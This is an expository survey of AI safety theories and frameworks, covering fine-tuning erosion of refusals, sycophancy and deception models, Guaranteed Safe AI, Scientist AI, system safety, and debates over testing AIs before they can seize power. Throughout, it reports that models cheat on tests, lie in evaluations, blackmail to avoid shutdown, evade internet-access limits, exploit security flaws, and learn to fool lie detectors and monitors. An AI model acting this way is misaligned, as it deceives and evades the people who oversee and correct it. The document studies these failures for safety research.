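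The results matched the direction of all three predictions, but Huang and colleagues call them "consistency evidence" because they did not measure the forces themselves. Varied refusals might also last longer for a more ordinary reason, perhaps because they teach the model a more general rule. Ji and colleagues had already reported the reversal and named the rebound effect. The theory's final equation covers only SFT on limited data, not DPO or RLHF.

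### How data shape what a model learns

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to describe statistical models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights compute the same function. A neural network's loss landscape, which gives the loss for every possible setting of the weights, has both broad flat regions and narrow valleys. The theory relates the shape of a low-loss region to the complexity of the solution found there.

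The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this shape. Around a low point, take all the settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the volume of this region shrinks as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

With two weights and a loss of a² + b², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is only a², the second weight does not matter, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, and λ is ½. A smaller coefficient means more settings work almost equally well, which makes the solution simpler in the theory's sense. The coefficient also depends on features of the loss that curvature does not measure. For example, a loss of a²b² has a coefficient of ½ and no curvature in any direction at the origin, even though it rises when both weights move away from zero.

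A Bayesian learner with n training examples approximately prefers the solution with the lowest value of

n · L + λ · log n

where L is the average loss per example. Consider two rules a model might learn for the bank request. The simple rule is to refuse any email that mentions a bank and a password, and the complicated one is to refuse to help with deception. Say the complicated rule has a coefficient 10 higher but a loss 0.001 lower. The learner prefers the simple rule until it has seen about 117,000 examples. If the developer adds enough disguised scams and legitimate requests from security trainers to make the difference in loss 0.01, the switch comes after about 9,100 examples. (These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the coefficients of such rules.)

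The theory's proponents describe alignment as data engineering. Developers use much the same networks and optimisation methods to make a model safer as to make it more capable, and mainly change the data. The proponents conjecture that patterns in the data determine the shape of the loss landscape, which determines the stages of learning and, through them, the algorithms in the finished model. If they could reverse this chain, they could start with the algorithm they wanted and find data to produce it.

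Researchers have measured part of the chain in real language models. They cannot calculate the coefficient exactly, so they estimate it by sampling weights close to the trained ones. In a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters, changes in the estimate divided training into stages, including one in which the model learned to continue repeated patterns. In Pythia, a family of larger open models, the coefficient was closely related to how far a model could be compressed.

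Neither result concerns refusals. Proponents still only hope to choose data that produces a particular safe algorithm. The calculation with n examples describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which ordinary training resembles only loosely. A preference for simple solutions could also be bad for safety if the simplest rule that fits the data is to behave well only in tests. Proponents don't claim that success would guarantee safety.

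### Misbehaviour as a rational choice

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) try to explain three familiar failures: sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), hallucination (stating falsehoods with confidence) and deception. They treat a language model as an agent that makes the best choice it can given its beliefs about the world, but none of the beliefs available to it is accurate.

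Their main concept, Berk-Nash rationalizability, comes from the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo. Roughly, an action is rationalizable if it belongs to a self-justifying set, meaning one in which each action is the best choice under some belief that fits the evidence the agent would get from a mixture of the set's actions. If the agent learns and chooses as the theory assumes, it should eventually stop taking actions that belong to no such set.

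Imagine a user who shows a chatbot a scam email and insists that it comes from his bank. The chatbot can agree or correct him. Users approve of agreement with probability p_S and of correction with probability p_H, but the chatbot can only imagine worlds in which the two probabilities add up to one. It believes that agreeing pleases users with probability θ and that correcting them does so with probability 1 − θ. If it agrees a share x of the time, the belief that best fits its experience is

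θ = x · p_S + (1 − x) · (1 − p_H)

It agrees when θ is above 0.5 and corrects the user when θ is below 0.5.

| Users approve of agreeing | Users approve of correcting | θ after only agreeing | θ after only correcting | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.2 | 0.2 | Corrects the user |
| 60% | 80% | 0.6 | 0.2 | Keeps whichever habit it has |
| 20% | 40% | 0.2 | 0.6 | Switches back and forth |
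| 80% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 | Agrees |

In the second row, correcting the user is the better choice, but a chatbot that always agrees wins approval 60% of the time and wrongly infers that corrections would succeed only 40% of the time. Because it never corrects the user, it gets no evidence against this estimate. An agent with accurate beliefs would correct the user whenever p_H is greater than p_S, but for the mistaken agent, honesty is the only rationalizable action if p_H is above 50% and p_S is below it. On this account, rewarding honesty more than flattery isn't enough to ensure honesty.

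The theory uses the same model for hallucination, with a fluent falsehood in place of agreement and a less polished truth in place of correction. It models deception separately, with an agent that underestimates the risk of being caught. If even the highest risk the agent can believe in is too low, no amount of punishment will teach it to stop deceiving.

Xu and colleagues claim that safety is a discrete phase, like ice or water, and does not vary continuously with the size of the reward. They tested this on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2. The models had instructions to maximise user satisfaction, and in each of 50 rounds they chose between agreeing with the user and correcting them. They could see the results of the previous ten rounds. The experiment did not change the models' weights, so any learning took place within the prompt.

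The results broadly matched the four rows of the table. The models were mostly honest where the theory predicted they would be, varied a lot between runs when users usually approved of both kinds of answer, and switched most often when users rarely approved of either. But a much simpler learner, which repeats an answer that has just won approval and otherwise switches, would show some of the same patterns. It would switch 75% of the time when users approve of each answer 25% of the time, and 25% of the time when they approve of each 75% of the time. This learner has no beliefs about honesty, and its behaviour changes gradually with the approval rates. Averages over whole regions cannot distinguish this gradual change from a sudden jump at 50%.

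An agent that always takes the better-looking of two options switches abruptly at some point, even if all its beliefs are correct. Mistaken beliefs change where the switch happens and create the regions where the agent gets stuck or goes back and forth. By contrast, the best model under RLHF with a KL penalty changes smoothly as the rewards change, so the two theories differ on how suddenly a trained model's behaviour should shift.

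The deception experiment is weaker evidence, because its results may show only that the models follow instructions. An agent that exploited a security flaw gained 100 points if it got away with it and lost 100 if it was caught, while reporting the flaw always earned 10. Exploiting the flaw therefore had a higher expected score than reporting it only if the chance of being caught was below 45%. One group of agents was told to put that chance below 10% and rarely revise this belief, even after failures. These agents kept exploiting the flaw even when the actual chance of being caught was 100%. Another group was told to put the chance above 90%, and almost never exploited the flaw.

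A third group could learn from experience, within limits of 10% and 60%. These agents exploited the flaw less as the risk rose, but their behavior did not change sharply at 45%, and they often kept exploiting it to some extent above that level. Xu and colleagues count this as support for the theory, because both actions remain rationalizable for such an agent. But a theory that allows both actions is compatible with almost any mixture of them, and the only group that could learn showed no discrete phases.

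They propose designing models that cannot form the beliefs that make unsafe actions look worthwhile. They suggest, for example, a separate risk assessor that cannot report a risk below a set minimum. This might well make a system more cautious, but the assessor's reports would be false whenever the real risk was lower than that minimum. Its designers would also have to know in advance which mistaken beliefs lead to harm.

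### Where the theories overlap and disagree

The table sets the theories against the five requirements, treating the gradient and curvature accounts together.

| Requirement | Gradients and curvature | Reversal | Singular learning theory | Mistaken beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Takes the ideal answers as given | Takes a judge's verdicts as given | None | Takes a list of unsafe actions as given |
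| Generalisation | Partly ranks training data by the damage they do | Predicts that varied refusals last longer | Its main aim, untested on refusals | Regions of behaviour in a game with two choices |
| Pressure | A growth law that still needs testing | Covers short fine-tuning only | Predicts when more data favour a more complex solution | Warns that a bigger reward for honesty may not help |
| Composition | Damage from later training | Effects of reversing and repeating training | Little | None |
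| Evidence | An overlap score, available after training | Warns that good behaviour can hide a quick relapse | Possibly a measure of a model's internal structure | Depends on beliefs that are hard to measure |

The curvature and reversal accounts both try to explain why harmless training weakens refusals. They could describe the same process, the first in terms of the model's weights and the second in terms of its answers, but they emphasise different causes. In the curvature account, the damage depends on how the new task interacts with the sensitive directions. In the reversal account, it also depends on how varied the model's refusals were. Both could fit the earlier finding that training on conversation summarising damaged Llama's refusals but hardly affected Gemma's, though neither predicted it.

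The two theories also imply different rates of damage. Under the curvature account, doubling the length of early training multiplies the damage by sixteen. In the simplified version of the reversal account, the rate of harmful answers grows by a roughly constant percentage with each step while they are still rare. Both curves rise slowly at first and then steepen, so researchers would need frequent measurements early in training to tell them apart. They would also need to record both the log-probability of ideal answers and the rate of harmful ones, because the two theories define damage differently.

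The theories' assumptions also conflict in places. Huang and colleagues assume that the interactions between examples keep roughly the same pattern during fine-tuning, while Springer and colleagues criticize earlier theories for assuming a fixed geometry. According to singular learning theory, ordinary curvature can also miss important structure in the flat parts of the landscape, which the curvature account treats as negligible.

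The curvature account fits more easily with the idea that training selects a persona. Springer and colleagues suggest that a feature such as OpenAI's "toxic persona" shows what changed in a misaligned model, while geometry explains why it changed. *Epistemic Traps* mostly concerns other facts, such as sycophancy, which the other theories don't specifically explain. It doesn't explain why refusals are shallow or why maths problems would weaken them.

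Independent evidence is much stronger for the facts than for the explanations. Bach and colleagues confirmed the shallow pattern that Qi, Panda and colleagues had found, using a different pair of Llama models. Their study and those by Springer and colleagues and Huang and colleagues all found that harmless fine-tuning reduced safety, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues had found in 2023. But the tests described here of the gradient, curvature, reversal and mistaken-belief theories all come from the teams that proposed them. The prediction about narrowness would be a good first test for an outside group, since it requires only small open models and Huang and colleagues have published their code.

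## Frameworks built on guarantees or on the whole system

Theories of fine-tuning are attempts to work out what training has done to a model. Engineers can sometimes avoid having to understand an unreliable part by building the rest of the machine to limit the damage that part can do. Some proposals would do this for AI with mathematical proofs, and others with rules and institutions. Bengio's Scientist AI would instead replace the unreliable part with one that has no goals.

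### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss the inputs that matter. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

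Dalrymple and colleagues propose adding three components to an AI system. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI will meet the specification as long as the world model is accurate. They rank possible versions of each component by how much safety each version would provide if it worked.

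| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a black-box simulator (0–1) | Learned models of cause and effect that people can test or fully audit (2–3) | Models proved to follow from physics, or a specification that holds in every possible world (4–5) |
| Specification (0–7) | None, human judges' intuitions, or rules in ordinary language that an AI interprets (0–2) | Hand-written rules for limited properties, or formal rules with some learned or AI-written parts (3–5) | Hand-written rules for safety in general, or for everything people might want (6–7) |
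| Verifier (0–10) | No figures, or various kinds of test (0–3) | Automated attacks, including ones that would eventually cover every input (4–7) | Known coverage after a finite time, a sound limit on the failure rate, or a proof short enough for people to read (8–10) |

They say that strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above. On these scales, RLHF's specification is at roughly level 1, because it relies on raters' judgements, and constitutional AI's is at roughly level 2. Neither technique has an explicit world model.

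### A water tank with a proof

Consider a neural network that controls the pump of a water tank. Let x be the water level in centimetres above or below its target. The tank overflows or runs dry when x passes 10 in either direction, so the specification is |x| ≤ 10. Every minute the network makes a change u(x), while rain and demand add an unpredictable change w. The next level is

x′ = x + u(x) + w, with |w| ≤ 1

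This is the world model. It limits w without predicting it. Suppose the verifier proves that, at every level from −10 to 10, the network's choice brings the water at least a fifth closer to its target:

|x + u(x)| ≤ 0.8 · |x|

The next level is then at most 0.8 × 10 + 1, or 9 centimetres, from the target. A tank that starts within its limits therefore stays within them forever, and proving this doesn't require knowing how the network computes its outputs.

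The proof holds only while the model does, and a burst pipe could move the level by more than 1 centimetre. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in any given minute, whatever happened earlier, the tank stays safe for n minutes with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, this guarantee is 99.86% for a day but only 59% for a year. If ε is one in a billion, it is 99.95% for a year. The proof does not give a value for ε, so engineers have to estimate it from experience. By the 3/n rule, they would need 3 billion minutes without a surprise to support a figure of one in a billion. That is about 5,700 years for one tank, or just under six years for a thousand similar tanks.

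The same mathematics can make a much less trustworthy controller safe. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's plan for a British research programme she directs, describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. A language model could choose the pump settings while the monitor checked that each choice kept |x + u| at 9 or less, and handed control to the proven network if one did not. As long as the world model was correct, the level would never pass 10, even if the language model chose settings that would otherwise flood the building.

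### The step that fails for a chatbot

Proofs about chatbots are possible if the specification covers only text. For example, proving that a filter blocks every request containing "password" requires no world model. The filter would still be a point fix, because the specification doesn't cover effects outside the text, such as whether a neighbour loses their savings.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. Designers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to identify a neural network's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, might track harm well until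 a system optimised for it. The specification is therefore the first component to fail, and any attempt to fix it demands more of either the world model or the verifier.

One objection is that nobody can model the world accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is weaker where knowledge is poor. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. They also argue that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

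The reply about uncertainty works well for the tank, since the model allows any w up to 1. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling people similarly, by having the verifier check a set of possible behaviours. But if the model allows the neighbour to do anything, she might send her savings to anyone who writes to her, and the verifier would have to reject every email. To approve any, the model needs an assumption about how she reads her mail, and it is hard to see how anyone could put a trustworthy ε on that assumption.

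The reply about dangerous AI is weaker. Such an AI might have an accurate model of the world that nobody could audit, and even Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and interpretable. An AI also doesn't need to understand much about the world to write a successful scam email.

The formula also assumes that an agent encounters errors in the world model only by chance, but a capable agent may search for them. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got around limits on their internet access, and an ε estimated from less capable models would probably have been too low for these models.

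Dalrymple and colleagues accept that writing specifications is hard, but point out that most other approaches to safety also need a formal statement of what to optimise for. They expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidates give different results. Designers can sometimes specify safety for a whole system even when they cannot do so for one of its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision even though nobody has a formula for recognising a pedestrian. Similarly, a bank could prove that its payment system never sends money to a new recipient within 24 hours. The scam email would still arrive, but the neighbour would have a day to change her mind.

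### The British programme changes course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has backed this approach with £59 million. Its programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. One aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should reach users only through "gatekeepers", systems that verify the AI's outputs.

In late 2025 ARIA abandoned the part of the programme meant to develop specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. He adds that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved its £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs.

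Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* adds that progress in AI has falsified the hypothesis that high-risk models might not become openly available. ARIA now concentrates on cybersecurity. It cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical systems, although the first projects will run to completion. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall. The idea has a good precedent in an American defence programme, whose verified software withstood sustained attack by testers on systems that included a crewed helicopter.

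The programme, which ends in late 2027, has largely moved from proving things about AI to proving things about what AI produces. That seems sensible, because a proof about a firewall holds no matter which model wrote the firewall. But this approach won't stop a chatbot from writing the bank email, and it doesn't quite escape the problem of generalisation. Ammann notes that how much AI can help with proofs depends on how reliable and aligned it is, and she lists how well alignment methods will continue to generalise as one of the programme's open questions.

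### An AI with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who also co-wrote the paper on guarantees, would prefer to build AI without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed such a system, called Scientist AI. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues give a formal argument for its safety.

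The core of the system is a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a set of starting beliefs and the training data. Those data would record most sentences as something somebody said. For example, they would record as fact that an email claims to come from a bank, but leave open whether it does. The predictor would have to estimate the probability that it does, since the answer helps to explain why the email exists. A second model, the explainer, would suggest other statements that might help with the estimate, as a proof sketch helps someone judge a conjecture. Bengio and colleagues hope that a predictor trained this way would learn to explain what people say without adopting their aims.

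The predictor can also work as a guardrail. It estimates the probability p of a named harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, log[p/(1 − p)], by more than a threshold α. Suppose the neighbour has a 0.1% chance of losing her savings if the system withholds the scam email and a 1% chance if it releases it. The log-odds rise by 2.3, so a guardrail with α = 1 blocks the email. If the bank's security trainer had asked for the same text, the risk might rise only from 0.1% to 0.12%, which would raise the log-odds by 0.18, and the system would release the email. The same calculation could be used to block another AI's actions.

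Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers, a property that Bengio and colleagues call consequence invariance. RLHF lacks this property because it rewards answers for their effect on the people who rate them.

### What the guarantee assumes

Bengio and colleagues prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C · R

If all the predictors that random initialisation could produce are grouped by training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is an upper bound on how much training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The inequality follows almost directly from these definitions, so the argument depends on whether R and C are both small.

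They expect R to be small because the serious harms they have in mind would require many false reassurances that fit together. Suppose a plan needs 20 of them, and a random predictor gives each with an independent probability of 10%. Only one predictor in 10²⁰ would give all 20. This is the same calculation as for ten independent safety measures, and it also fails if the errors have a common cause, such as the weights that produce all of a network's answers. Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o shows how easily those answers can shift together.

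Bengio and colleagues could reply that GPT-4o had learned its characters by imitating people, and that their way of preparing data should prevent this. But their approach needs a method for labelling the data, and they give only requirements for one, not a finished algorithm. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* also reports that Bengio planned to use open-source models to train the system. If training started from those models' weights, an argument about random initialisation would no longer apply directly.

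The theorem covers only a predictor that turns out to be dangerous in itself, not misuse, honest mistakes, hostile prompts, agents that use the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. Its guarantee also depends on what the predictor could have learned from its data, so an honest predictor might approve a dangerous plan if nothing in the data suggested the danger. According to Bengio, a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, which would make this one expensive.

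By late 2026 Scientist AI was still a research project. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop it, describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and says the team has proposed experiments to test them. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the system's core components. In November, LawZero's research page still described Scientist AI's uses as expected and mentioned no finished system. Bengio says in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that LawZero has turned to shorter-term goals. It now wants to show that another way of training AI need not lead to reward hacking, in which a system cheats at its task and tries to hide it.

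### Safety as a property of the whole arrangement

System safety is a branch of engineering that studies accidents in automated systems. Its practitioners hold that technical design alone cannot make such a system safe. They also examine how people use it, whom it affects, and the formal and informal rules around it. For the bank email, they would look at the chatbot's developer, the email provider, the bank's payment rules, and whoever answers when the neighbour phones to ask if the message is real.

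*AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) applies this view to language models. It starts from what Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the field, called the curse of flexibility. Physical limits constrain people who design machines, but software lets designers attempt far more than they can do safely. In the end, Leveson writes, "nobody understands what the software should do or even what it should not do." Engineers can write down the requirements for a tank controller because it has one job, but there is no such list for a general assistant.

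In their view, RLHF does not fill this gap. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to be helpful and harmless but mostly let the raters decide what those words meant. In training with AI feedback, a model picked the less harmful of two answers, so a harmful answer could be chosen if the other was worse.

The Bradley–Terry formula supports this, because its predictions don't change when the same number is added to every reward. Suppose raters compare a complete scam email with one that lacks a link. Their choices can show that the incomplete email is better, but no number of such comparisons will show whether it is acceptable. Including a refusal among the answers provides a reference point, but only if the developer has already decided that refusing is safe. A refusal could do harm if the user were the neighbour, asking whether the email was genuine.

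Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues also claim that language models cannot honestly express uncertainty because they lack the capacity for introspection. That claim now looks too strong. Researchers at LawZero disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and found that the models could identify which sentence had been affected, often with perfect accuracy. However, detecting a disturbance is very different from knowing how likely an answer is to be right.

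Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues accept that RLHF has improved language models in various ways, but call it "woefully insufficient" for safety. They are convincing when they criticize its target as vague. But a developer can't determine from looking at the wider system alone whether a model will still refuse a request after the next round of training.

### What the model cannot see

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument from phishing. A phishing email can be ordinary, they point out, because the harm comes from the attachment or the web page behind the link, and the model that writes the email has access to neither. The user who wants the neighbour's password reveals the intent by explaining the plan, but a more careful fraudster would ask only for a polite reminder that a customer should update her details.

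Suppose one such request in 1,000 comes from a fraudster whose wording is indistinguishable from everyone else's. A model will refuse the same share of honest requests as fraudulent ones, so it will turn away 999 honest users for every fraudster. Better training can't improve this ratio, because the prompt doesn't contain the information the model needs to tell them apart. This firm prediction about the limits of safety training requires no theory of what happens inside the network.

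Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences against misuse outside the model. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses already catch phishing, whether a person or a model wrote it. A company that hosts a model can also review hundreds of past requests from one account, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor still think attacking models in tests is useful, mainly as an early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do.

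Their essay is mostly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. They also allow exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

### When the danger starts in the model

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, objects to blanket claims that safety is or is not a property of the model. It argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that deciding where each belongs takes careful judgement.

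Changing the model while keeping everything else the same can show where a danger comes from. In the insecure-code experiment, the questions were innocent and only the fine-tuning had changed, so the malicious answers came from the model. But in the polite-reminder case, a model with perfect values would still help the fraudster.

The title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is right about the final outcome, because whether anyone gets hurt depends on the setting. But designers need to know what a model is likely to do before they can decide which tools to withhold or which actions to monitor; a spam scanner, for example, would not have helped Hugging Face when OpenAI's models attacked it.

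### Governing use instead of the technology

Dhar and Sedoc (2026), of New York University, take a view close to Narayanan and Kapoor's but base it on a different claim. Their paper, *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, argues that hard guarantees from the technology are "practically impossible", and that laws and company rules should govern what people use it for.

Their evidence comes from DBOT, a system of AI agents they built to value companies the way their colleague Aswath Damodaran does. Without new information, Damodaran gives the same valuation each time, but DBOT's valuations vary, with about two-thirds falling within 7% of their average. Dhar and Sedoc could reduce this variation but not eliminate it. They propose that developers measure it for each use, so that operators and regulators can decide whether it is acceptable. An architect might welcome varied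 house designs, for example, but a patient in mental health care would not want advice that changed from one run to the next.

Variation is a poor measure of safety by itself. If DBOT overvalued every company by exactly 50%, its variation would be zero. Much of the variation in a language model's answers usually comes from drawing each token at random, though Dhar and Sedoc blame the transformer architecture. An operator can largely switch off this randomness, which would make the answers more consistent but no more accurate.

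They make a better point about composition, with a small example of one correction disturbing something else. A new OpenAI model that had supposedly overcome sycophancy was also firmer in its opinions and more pessimistic about financial markets, which they assume nobody intended. They discovered these changes only by running the model.

Dhar and Sedoc model AI regulation on finance. In the 1990s, regulators fined many American brokers and banks. New laws followed, and firms set up compliance departments. For AI, Dhar and Sedoc suggest that financial applications might have to disclose their variation, and that companion chatbots might need age checks, limits on the relationship and ways to detect a user at risk. Such rules can protect people from harm that depends on how a product is used. They would not have applied to the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved no customers.

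"Practically impossible" is also too sweeping. Engineers can give a guarantee for a tank, though not for an assistant that anyone can ask anything. A rule about use can make a guarantee possible by narrowing a system's task enough to specify it. A regulation that allowed language models to run pumps only behind a monitor would do this.

### How the frameworks score

In the table, system safety includes Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

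| Requirement | Guaranteed Safe AI | Scientist AI | System safety | Governing use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Met for narrow tasks, but not for harm in general | Not met, because someone else has to name the harm | Partly met, because it asks who is affected but gives no general definition | Partly met, through limits for each use |
| Generalisation | Met wherever the world model holds | Argued for, but untested | Partly met, since it predicts failure where the prompt lacks the necessary information | Not met |
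| Pressure | Partly met, since a stronger AI can defeat the proof only by acting outside the world model | A limit that depends on two unmeasured quantities | Not met | Not met |
| Composition | Met for parts with their own proven specifications | Left to future work | Its main subject, but without predictions | Not met, though it notes side effects |
| Evidence | Met by a proof and checks that the world model still holds | Partly met by proposed experiments | Partly met by monitoring real misuse | Partly met by measured variation |

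Guaranteed Safe AI scores best because, for narrow tasks, it does not have to predict the AI's behaviour. For an open-ended assistant, it lacks an adequate specification, so the verifier has nothing to prove. Scientist AI could help by estimating harm that nobody can define formally. The specification would then be a description in ordinary language that an AI interprets, which is only level 2 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale.

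Many real systems fall between the tank and the chatbot. Suppose a bank uses a language model to chat with customers and make payments for them. Engineers can prove that the payment system never exceeds a customer's limit or pays a new recipient without a delay, whatever instructions the model sends. They have no comparable proof that the model's messages won't lead a customer to approve a bad payment, so the bank still has to rely on safety training, tests and monitoring for the conversation.

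## Whether AI safety needs a unifying theory

A bank can run a customer chatbot without a theory of why it behaves well. If one of the chatbot's messages misleads a customer into approving a bad payment, she complains, the bank refunds her, and the developer trains the next version not to repeat the mistake. This looks like a counterexample to the last premise of the critics' argument, that safety requires a theory that predicts failures. But the bank's method works because somebody notices the payment, the bank can repay the money, and the chatbot does nothing to hide what it did. People who think AI safety needs a theory expect that some failures will not meet these conditions.

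### When the first failure may be the last

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) that developers can safely test an AI only while it is unable to overpower everyone. He compares this to a country that is considering Bob as its dictator and tests him by letting him play dictator of a town. The townspeople can still beat Bob up or deny him the job, so his good behaviour is little evidence of what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI's good behaviour while betrayal would fail is little evidence of how it would act once betrayal could succeed, and by then nobody could correct a bad result.

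A theory of how the AI thinks could connect the two situations by showing which laboratory test puts it in the same state of mind as the real opportunity. But the real opportunity would also be the theory's first serious test. Soares compares this with Newtonian mechanics, which had passed an enormous number of tests but would still give wrong answers to anyone sending a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. Newton's formula for kinetic energy is wrong by about one part in two billion at the speed of an orbiting satellite, but it gives less than a third of the true value at nine-tenths of the speed of light.

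Soares does not think a theory would be enough. He expects that understanding how AI systems work would make them more powerful before it made them safe, and he doubts that regulators could tell a real solution from a merely plausible one without a mature science. He would recognise such a science by what its practitioners could do, such as write by hand a program that people previously knew how to produce only by training a model, or predict a strange failure before anyone found it. His main advice is to stop and look for another route to a good future, and his backup plan is to make AI a science again.

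In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls the same difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes", but is more hopeful about it. He distinguishes safe inputs, where an AI could not get away with going rogue, from dangerous ones, where it could. Developers would first get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs and make sure it isn't faking. They would then study how it generalises until they had good reason to trust it on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet. Finally, they would give it instructions that rule out rogue behaviour on those inputs. He considers preventing faking the hardest step and writing the instructions probably the easiest.

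Carlsmith gives an example of how developers might study generalisation. An AI could do most of its tasks better by pressing a button that gives it more computing power, but its developers never want it to press the button. They train it on many kinds of conversation, leaving out those with New York Jets fans, then check whether it ignores the button the first time it talks to one. If this works for fans of several American football teams, they can reasonably expect it to work for Miami Dolphins fans. This doesn't require a theory of cognition, but it does require the new case to resemble the old ones, and Carlsmith admits that a real chance to seize power may not resemble anything developers can safely try.

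Carlsmith is confident that his own best friend, his equivalent of Bob, would not kill him given the chance, although the friend has never had the chance. He also cites the moon landing as a complex project that worked on the first attempt where safety was at stake. His main disagreement with Soares is over the size of the leap. He thinks people have worried too much about the case where an AI's good motives must survive its transformation into a vastly superhuman AI. If the AI refuses its first opportunity to escape and improve itself, that transformation doesn't happen, and developers can build the next generation with its help.

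Several small leaps can still add up to a large risk. If one big leap has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, ten independent smaller leaps are safer only if each has less than a 6.7% chance. Carlsmith expects each success to make later leaps easier, because it gives evidence that the method works and adds a trustworthy AI assistant to help with the next one.

Carlsmith wants "a mature science of AI generalization", which is a more modest goal than a unifying theory. Such a science could consist of many local rules, as in Cartwright's patchwork, and rest largely on studies of behaviour. In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he adds that an AI with strange motives might still be dependable enough. Image classifiers also make mistakes no person would, but people can rely on them for many purposes.

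### The case for correcting mistakes as they appear

In 2025, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote an internal memo because the newest models made him nervous. Models that had been through a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on programming tests and lying in evaluations, and most would blackmail people in invented scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he says the memo has not held up. In his team's automated audits, where one model tries to make another misbehave, Anthropic's models from September and November 2025 did much better than those from May.

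Leike credits simple interventions with reducing blackmail and similar behaviour. The team made some example answers, some reinforcement-learning prompts and some synthetic data for the reward model. He wrote in January 2026 that the behaviour had fallen to roughly zero in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and had stayed there. This is good evidence for repeated correction, because the team found the fix without needing a theory and it lasted through later releases. However, Leike was reporting on his own company's models, and he calls the audits very imperfect. The automated researchers that Anthropic described in August 2026 provide further evidence, since their best methods also worked on tests the researchers had not seen.

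Garriga-Alonso concludes more broadly from results like these that current strategies will suffice, and he left AI safety for that reason. In his essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he describes himself as fairly but not fully convinced. He cites an experiment in which a simulated trading agent used inside information after its managers hinted that they needed a profit. The rate of misbehaviour rose to nearly 100% when the researchers' instructions clearly encouraged it and fell to nearly 0% when they clearly discouraged it. Garriga-Alonso concludes that the agent had inferred that its managers wanted the illegal trade and was trying to please them. He also cites work by Cundy and Gleave, who trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity. The model's rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%, even though they never updated the detector to stop the model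 from learning to fool it.

The objection he takes most seriously is that current models behave well because they are too weak to take over the world. He replies that they are also too weak to hide plans to do so in their written reasoning, where nobody has seen any. That reply was fair for the models of 2025, but it is weaker now that OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

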